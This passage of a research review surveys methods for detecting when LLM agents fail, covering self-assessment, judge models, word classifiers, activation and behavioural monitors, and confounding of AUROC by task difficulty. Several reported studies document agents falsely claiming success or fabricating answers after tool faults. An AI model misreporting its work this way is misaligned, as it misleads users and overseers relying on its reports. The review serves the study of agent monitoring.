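| Xuan and colleagues | HotpotQA | rating from 0 to 100 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Xuan and colleagues | SimpleQA-verified | rating from 0 to 100 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

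The task affects how well models assess themselves, even when the models and the question put to them stay the same. In the table, P(True) averaged 0.79 on BFCL-v4 and 0.44 on airline for the same five models. The airline samples are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Similarly, the search agents were much better at assessing themselves on SimpleQA-verified than on HotpotQA.

The way of asking probably matters as well, since P(True) did better on HotpotQA than these stated numbers, although in tests with other models.

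Xuan and colleagues propose that the type of tool explains the difference. A search returns documents whether or not they contain the answer, so the agent may treat any search as a successful one. A code interpreter returns error messages when code fails. They tested the effect on confidence using questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong with and without tools. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training with search. On problems from the AIME 2024 math competition, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with a code interpreter.

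That experiment shows that tools can change a small model's confidence, but not that tool feedback makes that confidence a good failure detector. On the AIME problems, the trained agent with the code interpreter had an AUROC of only 0.49. Search itself also seems unlikely to be the problem, since the same search agents reached AUROCs of up to 0.87 on SimpleQA-verified.

Another possibility is that self-assessment works when failure is visible in the transcript. In ALFWorld, failed runs usually came close to the step limit, so the agent could often see that it had run out of steps before reaching the goal. On WebShop and airline, a run can end normally with the wrong product or a forbidden refund. On SWE-bench Pro, the reviewing agent could read the code but not run it, and plausible code looks much the same whether or not it works. In one case, the reviewer gave a failed one-line fix an 85%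 chance of success. When prompted to look for bugs, it noticed that another function would still leave out the new field and lowered its estimate to 25%.

This explanation fits most of the table, but it is a conjecture because none of these studies measured how visible the failures were. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT-5.2-Codex. With 100 tasks, all three changes could be due to chance.

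Model strength is a less likely explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models in the comparison, had a P(True) score of 0.82 on BFCL-v4, while the much stronger models on SWE-bench Pro did little better than guessing. A direct test would ask the same agent the same question on both HotpotQA and tool-use tasks, and compare failures that leave a visible trace with failures that don't.

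## How well can failure be detected from a single run?

Self-assessment and other single-run monitors need only one run of a task, so they can work on live traffic, where repeating a run may be unsafe or impossible.

A single-run monitor can act after the run ends, when it has the whole trajectory and can send a suspicious run to a reviewer. It can also act during the run, when it has only the steps so far but can still stop the agent, restart it or prompt it to recheck its work.

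### What one trajectory reveals

Naagarajan and Streif compared several signals on 660 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, completed the task in 64 of them.

| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions | 0.670 | | |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
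| A judge model's probability of failure | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Transcript length helps detect failure on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a rule that flags long runs does slightly worse than guessing. Repeated actions reveal an agent stuck in a loop, but most failures here were omissions, and an agent that stops too early may not have repeated anything. A check for tool errors scored 0.684 on a separate set of 165 runs.

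The text signal compares the agent's messages with those from successful runs. It scores lower on the airline and retail domains together than on either alone, probably because conversations in the two domains differ whether or not the agent succeeds. Its AUROC also fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer. A text monitor that does well with a simulated customer may therefore do worse with real ones.

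Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. The monitor measured how far the agent's activations before each action were from the average over successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. It detected failure better than the run's length and text did, by a margin too large to be chance. However, when Naagarajan and Streif dropped every run with a tool error, the monitor's AUROC was only 0.624. Activations are also distinct from outputs and behaviour, and a company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't read them.

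### How often do failed agents claim success?

Advani sorted 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs from eight models by their closing messages. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been refunded" marked a run as a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked it as an honest failure. These labels matched human labels on 91.5% of 200 runs. About 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest and the rest were unclear.

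| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. In telecom, the simulated customer can test whether the phone works, which may stop the agent from claiming a fix that didn't happen. Telecom is the only domain with such a check and had only 15 false successes, so there is too little data to tell whether the check has this effect.

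AppWorld gives a cleaner measurement because some of its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded success. This figure excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without an entry and two agent designs that always record success. The runs also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* counted a similar outcome after injecting tool faults. Of 2,100 runs, 17% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, or about a third of the failed runs. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Agents are evidently more honest about a failure when they receive a clear error message. They fabricated an answer in 38% of runs where a tool returned partial data that looked complete, but in 15% of runs where the system denied them access to a file.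 In another 78% of the runs with denied access, they reported the problem or gave no answer.

### Judge models as monitors

A common way to monitor an agent is to have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts each on τ²-bench, measuring how well they separated false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best AUROC, 0.640, with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

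Confident language seems to lower the judges' estimates of failure. They usually rated failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has almost certainly failed, but it makes the judges least useful for the failures that are hardest to notice.

Other tests of judges had poor results too. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, a Mistral judge with 24 billion parameters labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its probabilities ranked runs no better than chance. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that flagged 55% of failed runs and 5% of healthy ones. It caught all 21 cases where the agent drifted to another goal, but only 18% of those where a tool returned corrupted content. In an early version of the monitor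 in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a judge rejected 118 final answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The makers of most of these judges have since replaced them with newer models, which may do better. The transcript of the lamp exchange, for example, contains both the customer's wish for a less bright lamp and the brightness of the one she received, so a careful judge could find the mistake. Judging is probably easier when the judge only has to compare the outcomes of two runs, as in Bouchard and Chauhan's study.

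### Classifiers that count words

Advani's text classifiers use TF-IDF, which gives a word or pair of words more weight if it is frequent in one transcript and rare in the others. The classifiers then learn which weights are typical of false successes. On τ²-bench tasks outside the training data, boosted decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 and logistic regression reached 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters also reached 0.83.

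Some of that performance may come from recognising the domain. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes. A rule that ranked every airline or retail run as riskier than every telecom run would have an AUROC of 0.71. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC of logistic regression to between 0.79 and 0.83.

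The comparison with judges is also partly unfair, because the classifier's test had a much smaller share of false successes. The published precision and recall imply that they made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Advani reports that flagging the riskiest 10% of runs catches 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge, but when 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% can catch at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't have this limit, and the classifier still leads clearly on it, scoring 0.834 on the judges' test set, which Advani had balanced across domains.

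On AppWorld, the classifier read the sequence of calls to the apps and scored 0.95 at separating failed agents that claimed success from failed agents that admitted failure. The test contained no successful runs, so this score does not measure failure detection. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data without changing anything. If a task requires a change, a monitor can look for this pattern directly.

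### Monitors trained only on healthy runs

A word classifier needs labelled failures, which a company may not have. Dubey instead built monitors that learn only from runs that went well. At each step, the monitor records a numerical summary of the text, the agent's token probabilities, and details such as the tool it called and whether an error occurred. A small network predicts the next step from the previous ones. The monitor then measures the surprise, meaning how far the actual step differs from the prediction, and adds it up over the run:

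S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

z_t is the surprise at step t, measured relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If κ is 0.5 and the surprises at four successive steps are 0.3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the totals after each step are 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor would raise an alarm at the fourth step, although no single step was extreme. The monitor keeps a separate total for each type of signal and uses the highest.

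Dubey tested the main monitor by injecting failures into agents' runs. The results varied widely across nine sets of runs.

| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| A sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five sets |
| Malformed tool output | 5% to 50% |
| The wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor reliably detected changes in the agent's behaviour but often missed corrupted content that left the behaviour unchanged. Adding measures of content, such as whether a search result resembled the query, raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 27% to 58%.

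Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. In seven of these the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts and ranked the failures no better than chance. They raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even after recalibration for the higher temperature of these runs. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer and raised no false alarms.

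These monitors also need healthy runs from the same agent for calibration. When Dubey calibrated one on a Qwen agent and used it on a Llama agent with matching tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527 and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the Llama agent, the AUROC was 0.885.

On a public collection of 1,882 runs, the monitor was good at ranking failed runs above healthy ones (AUROC 0.745), but with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures. One reason is that 61% of those failures ended within three steps of the error, which left little time for surprise to build up.

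### Checking facts in code and repairing the run

Some errors are easy to detect with ordinary code. Dubey used tasks in which the agent had to collect figures and report a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 successful runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of successful runs. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

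To get this accuracy, someone has to write down what the task requires. That is feasible when a company runs many tasks of the same kind, but much harder for open-ended requests. Also, a check can compare the answer only with what the tools returned. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong number, the total will be wrong but still consistent with the tool's output.

Dubey then used the checks to repair failed runs. The system returned each of 55 wrong runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. Some of these second attempts would succeed by luck, so a control group continued without a hint.

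| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the control) | 16% |
| A prompt to recheck its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| A prompt to use the calculator | 28% |

Of the five repair methods, only telling the agent which check had failed clearly beat the control after correction for multiple tests. It recovered about 25 runs, only five more than the general prompt to recheck, which is weak evidence that naming the check works better. Across all 120 runs, naming the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke none of the correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

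*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also found that code checks helped in a system where a stronger language model supervised the agent. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

### Three predictors that read the sequence of steps

Other monitors learn from graded runs which sequences of steps tend to end in failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) first reduces every message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". It then builds a state machine whose current state is the last activity, with arrows to the activities that followed it in recorded runs. The machines for twelve datasets had only 7 to 43 states.

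The machine estimates how likely activity a is in state q as

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|)

where C(q, a) counts how often a followed q, C(q) counts everything that followed q, and |A| is the number of possible activities. Suppose there are four activities and "edit" followed "search" 59 times out of 96. Its probability is 60/100, and its surprise, −log₂ 0.6, is 0.74 bits. An activity that never followed "search" has a probability of 1/100 and a surprise of 6.6 bits. A classifier combines several measures of surprise with features of each state, such as how often the run visited it and how many errors occurred there.

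The state machine's highest AUROC was 0.941, on τ²-bench telecom. On SWE-agent, a set of programming runs, its AUROC was 0.799, compared with 0.720 for basic statistics such as length and activity counts. The gap was much smaller in a second comparison with matched classifiers (0.813 against 0.793), so most of the signal on those runs seems to be available without the state machine.

Cho and colleagues also built a live monitor for SWE-agent that raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run on average. Its precision was 85.9% and its recall 95.5%, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would give a slightly higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall (0.914 against 0.904). The same figures imply that the monitor flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so stopping every flagged run would stop most of the runs that would have succeeded.

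*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to make benchmarks cheaper to run. It trains one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. After each step, both use features such as the number of edits, the time since the last test, repeated actions and the text of error messages. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

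On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 0.95, the system stopped about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of those correctly. This saved 26% of all steps and changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. A lower threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of steps but changed the success rate by 4.1 points on average. Some features compare the run with the correct solution, which a monitor in use wouldn't have. Removing them reduced the steps saved only slightly, from 26% to 24.7%.

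Predicting failure was more reliable than predicting success. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of complex tool use, the failure classifier was right 96.6% of the time at the chosen threshold, while the success classifier never reached the confidence needed to stop a run. Shi and colleagues tested each agent with classifiers trained on other agents, but on the same tasks. This setup suits a benchmark that developers use repeatedly, but it does not show that the classifiers would work on new tasks.

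*FailFast*, the third predictor, is meant to stop programming agents that are likely to fail. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B eleven times on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using 350 issues for training and 100 for testing. The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. It learned to predict both the final result and how many of the issue's failing tests the code written so far would pass. It raises an alarm only after signs of failure at several steps, and never before step 20.

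The operator chooses what share of successful runs the monitor may stop by mistake. The table compares FailFast with a rule that uses only the number of steps.

| Successful runs it may stop | Failures caught by FailFast | Failures caught by step count | Tokens saved by FailFast | Tokens saved by step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
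| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

The same monitor saved 15% to 16% of tokens on three other models at the 5% setting. Part of its success comes from the issue itself, since it still caught 22.8% of failures at that setting without the agent's recent steps. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Continue or Restart?* that an adapted version was no better than guessing at telling failed from successful runs of the same task.

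When FailFast raises an alarm, a second component called RestartSmart starts a new run and offers the agent the code edits from the stopped run, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. At the 25% setting, this raised the share of solved issues from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%. The edits matter because many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Of the runs that would have succeeded, 8.8% failed after a restart with the edits, compared with 27.5% without them. Restarting with the edits used 43.8% more tokens than running the agent once without a monitor.

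An agent's reasoning text may also help detect failure. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin tracked how an agent's reasoning moved between general plans and small details, and used this to predict SWE-agent failures with an AUROC of 0.89. The method did not work on runs from Qwen3-30B or on a set of multiple-choice science questions.

### What does a single run offer that repetition cannot?

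The clearest advantage of checking a single run is that it takes little time and computation. Advani's classifier scores a run in about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge model. FailFast adds an estimated 0.1% to 0.6% to the agent's computation, while comparing one run with three others roughly quadruples it.

A single-run monitor can also intervene before the run ends. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for invalid actions, loops and reasoning that the agent's observations don't support. To test its guidance for loops and unsupported reasoning, they copied the agent's state at 200 points where the monitor had detected a problem, then continued one copy with guidance and the other without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with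 guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

Interventions can also do harm. When Ji and colleagues intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, its average reward on WebShop fell from 0.170 to 0.136. Intervening by mistake can spoil a run that was going well, while wrongly flagging a finished run takes up some of a reviewer's time.

In principle, a monitor that reads every step can also show where the error occurred. This works well for some errors. One of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool result has a form the tool can return. It caught only 46% of injected content corruption, but nearly all its alarms came within one step of the fault.

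Locating errors in general is much harder to evaluate. On three sets of failed τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, while a locator based on activations matched it only 12% to 53% of the time. Most of the agents in those runs had given up, and the labelling rule placed the error at the step where they did. High accuracy on such data may therefore show only that a method tends to choose late steps.

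A single-run monitor has no other attempt to compare with. If an agent misreads a product list in one run out of four, the other three runs can expose the mistake even if nothing in the faulty run looks unusual. A monitor with only the faulty run has to detect the mistake from that run alone. Most of the monitors described here also need earlier runs from a similar agent or domain, whereas comparing repeated runs can rank tasks by risk without training data.

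## Do these detectors recognise a failing run or only a hard task?

A detector can rank tasks by risk without being able to tell a failed run of a task from a successful one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Django web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A detector could ignore the runs and give each one the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

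The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 81 | correct | 81 |
| hard task | hard task | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy task | easy task | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy task | hard task | 1 | wrong | 0 |

The credits add up to 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But the 18 pairs that compare runs of the same task are all ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The score separates the hard task from the easy one but does not distinguish which runs of either task failed.

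### What a pooled score measures

Any pooled AUROC splits into two parts:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model made both runs on the same task, A_within is the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs. If a model has P_u failed and N_u successful runs on task u, then

w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u)

In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, which again gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

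The share w shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because the number of same-task pairs is proportional to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of tasks. A benchmark of 250 tasks like the two Django tasks would have 4,500 same-task pairs among 6.25 million, or 0.07%. The collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed have similar or lower shares.

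| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (programming) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| SWE-bench runs of Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| SWE-bench runs of Qwen3.6-35B | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 34.8% | |

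The "mixed outcomes" column gives the share of model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. Only these combinations allow successful and failed runs to be compared on the same task, and they are usually a minority. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28, so the remaining 45 had mixed outcomes.

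With w at 0.068%, a monitor that went from guessing to a perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if its ranking across tasks stayed the same. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that w is exactly zero when a study has just one run per task. The pooled AUROC then contains no comparison between runs of the same task.

### How far difficulty alone can go

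Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle" to see how high an AUROC they could get from task difficulty alone. It scores each run by how often the same model failed on its other attempts at the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, while the reported AUROCs for the monitors they surveyed are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

Leaving out the current run keeps its own outcome from leaking into its score, but Bulut shows that it also makes failed runs look safer than successful runs of the same task. In the easy Django task, the failed run has no failures among the other nine runs, while each successful run has one. The failed run therefore looks safest, and the within-task AUROC is 0. For within-task comparisons, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead give every run the task's overall failure rate, which makes the AUROC exactly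 0.5.

The oracle needs graded attempts at the same task, so it can't be used on a new task. A predictor that used only the issue text and the name of the code repository reached 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used the domain and the difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's makers reached 0.826. The oracle therefore shows how much of a pooled score could be explained by task difficulty. A particular monitor's within-task result is needed to tell how much of its score difficulty does explain.

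Difficulty is also a strong predictor in customer service. On τ²-bench, with about four runs per task, the same kind of oracle had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent setup. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on the same benchmark, comparing a run's outcomes with those of three others had an average AUROC of 0.68. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that agreement with three ungraded runs is a much weaker indicator of a task's difficulty than the grades of those runs would be.

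### Monitors within a single task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained their own predictors on features such as message length, errors, repetition and the text of the run so far. They also tested three of the single-run monitors already described: EarlyEval, Dubey's monitor trained on healthy runs, and their own rebuild of Cho and colleagues' state machine, based on its published description.

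| Monitor | Runs | When it scored the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictor | SWE-agent | after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Own predictor | SWE-agent | after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Own predictor | SWE-agent | after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Own predictor | SWE-rebench | after 2 to 20 turns | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| State machine | SWE-agent | after 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
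| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | before the first step | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | at the end | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor | SWE-rebench | late in the run | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

EarlyEval gives the clearest case. The monitor reaches a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent has done anything, so that performance must come entirely from the task. By the end of the run, the pooled AUROC has risen only to 0.77.

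The rebuilt state machine scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799, so a faulty reconstruction probably does not explain its weak early result. The tests also showed that evaluating early prediction on the first 25% of each run, a common method, leaks the run's final length. The size of that 25% depends on the final length, which is unknown until the run ends and by itself scored 0.614. The state machine scored 0.630 on the first 25% of each run, compared with 0.566 on a fixed number of turns of about the same length.

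Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did no better, averaging a within-task AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 during the first ten turns. The Laguna sample was large enough to make a true value of 0.554 or more unlikely, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Bulut found the same pattern in models solving maths problems without tools. A classifier that read the activations after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC was 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough failures and successes.

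### Later steps and weaker models

Run-level signals become stronger as a run goes on, at least on SWE-agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, because short runs drop out at later checkpoints and that alone could change the score. The within-task AUROC for these runs rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, it stayed near 0.5 even after twenty turns.

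Failures were also harder to detect in stronger models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and its monitor's within-task AUROC was −0.662. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. With about 29 mixed tasks per model and two comparisons per task, chance alone would typically move each model's figure by up to 0.15 in either direction. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), and it also appears in SWE-agent, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama 3 model and 0.569 for the largest. But the models differ in more than capability, so this doesn't show that capability is the cause.

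Even a finished run can be hard for a current model to judge. In *Executable Prefix Values*, judges built on GPT-6 found a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. One human annotator flagged none of the ten successful runs and 63% of the failed runs they read, while a second flagged one successful run and 77% of the failed runs they read. These rates are rough because there were only ten successful runs, but they suggest that finished runs contain evidence of failure that the judges did not use well.

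### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested which kind of information is more useful when tokens are limited by replaying recorded runs. At each step, a policy picked an unsolved task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random. The tokens used in that run counted against the budget. The goal was to solve as many different tasks as possible within the budget.

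The simplest policy, round-robin, took the tasks in turn. A second policy ranked tasks by how often a different model had solved them, divided by their average token use. A third, Thompson sampling, started from the other model's results but updated its estimate for a task after each attempt. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B with a budget of 2 million tokens.

| Policy | Tasks solved out of 500 |
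|---|---|
| Round-robin | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from another model | 166.6 |
| Ranking with the true success rates | 172.9 |

The stopping test used the Laguna-XS.2 runs on 250 tasks held out from tuning. The state machine scored each run after five turns, and the policy abandoned runs that scored above a threshold. When the policy stopped runs but did not choose tasks, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and did no better than round-robin. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, a difference that chance could explain.

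They also simulated better monitors to find out how accurate one must be for stopping runs to help. Stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million, whereas the real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. If the simulated monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. With a small budget, a policy that chooses tasks well mostly runs easy ones, so there are probably few failures left to stop.

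The replay favours task selection in some respects. The other model had already attempted the same tasks ten times, and the average costs came from the full record of the model under test. On SWE-rebench, where the history came from less similar runs, Thompson sampling solved 46.1 tasks with that history and 52.5 without it. The policies could also skip hard tasks, which a customer service agent usually can't do. The monitor acted after five turns, when its signal was still weak.

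### When stopping does help

FailFast, the programming monitor from Wang and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It waits until step 20. Part of its training compares failed and successful runs of the same issue at a similar stage, so difficulty alone can't separate them. It saved tokens at every setting, but whether stopping a run also leads to more solved tasks depends on what the agent does next.

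Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

The condition also works for only the runs that a monitor stops, where p is the share that would have failed. At FailFast's loosest setting, p was 58.8%. Restarting from scratch rescued 20.2% of the stopped runs that would have failed and spoiled 27.5% of those that would have succeeded, so p had to exceed 0.275/(0.202 + 0.275), or 57.7%. The monitor barely passed that threshold, and the success rate rose by only 0.2 points. Restarting with the earlier code edits rescued 28.9% and spoiled 8.8%, which lowered the threshold to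 23.3%, and the success rate rose by 5.2 points.

In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.936 often made results worse. When it made an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 undo and retry suspicious actions on HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.0%. The best result was on ALFWorld, where an agent that usually failed improved from 5.8% to 8.6%. The AUROC was pooled across 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. But Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA, so poor prediction is not the whole problem.

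### Scoring a task or scoring each run

Detectors based on repeated runs may also be recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of the question, from confidence, which is a property of a particular response. The agreement share, answer entropy and the graph score from *GraphACM* all measure uncertainty in this sense. They give every run of a task the same score, so their within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

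A detector can instead score each run by the share of other runs that gave the same answer. Two invented tasks with ten runs each show when this works.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong runs | 3, each with a different answer | 7, all with the same answer |
| Agreement share for the task | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answer entropy for the task (bits) | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Score of each correct run | 6/9 | 2/9 |
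| Score of each wrong run | 0 | 6/9 |
| Within-task AUROC of the run scores | 1 | 0 |

In task A, every correct run has more support than every wrong one, so the ranking is correct in all 21 pairs. In task B, the reverse is true, and the ranking is wrong in all 21. The task-level scores don't show this difference, because the agreement share is the same for both tasks and entropy makes task B look safer.

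More generally, a correct run outranks a wrong run if more runs gave the correct answer than gave the wrong run's answer. The within-task AUROC is therefore the share of wrong runs whose answer is less common than the correct one, with ties counting half. Choosing the run with the highest score is the same as taking a majority vote.

The main studies of repeated runs did not measure this. Mehta and *GraphACM* gave each task one score and one label. Bouchard and Chauhan scored individual runs but graded only one per task, so w is zero in their AUROCs too. Mehta's difficulty controls on HotpotQA reduce the influence of difficulty by comparing similar questions, but they don't compare runs of the same question. Mehta's ten graded runs per question would allow that comparison.

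*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared correct with wrong answers to the same question, using single answers produced without tools. It sampled 30 answers per question from nine models on four reasoning benchmarks. P(True) ranked the correct answer higher in 62.3% of pairs. A plain yes-or-no self-rating did so in 52.2%, although after rescaling it matched overall accuracy better than P(True) did. A vote weighted by P(True) needed ten answers to reach the accuracy that an ordinary vote reached with 18.6 on average. Self-assessment can therefore add information about individual answers that agreement alone does not provide.

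### AUROCs that predict different things

The published scores also differ in what they predict.

| Study | What receives a score | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | ten runs of a question | the most common answer is wrong |
| *GraphACM* | ten runs of a task | fewer than half of the runs succeed |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | one reference run | that run fails |

Suppose an agent gives the correct answer in four of ten runs and a different wrong answer in each of the other six. Mehta labels this a success because the correct answer is the most common, while *GraphACM* labels it a failure. Bouchard and Chauhan's label depends on the single run they grade, which would fail about 60% of the time if it behaved like the other ten.

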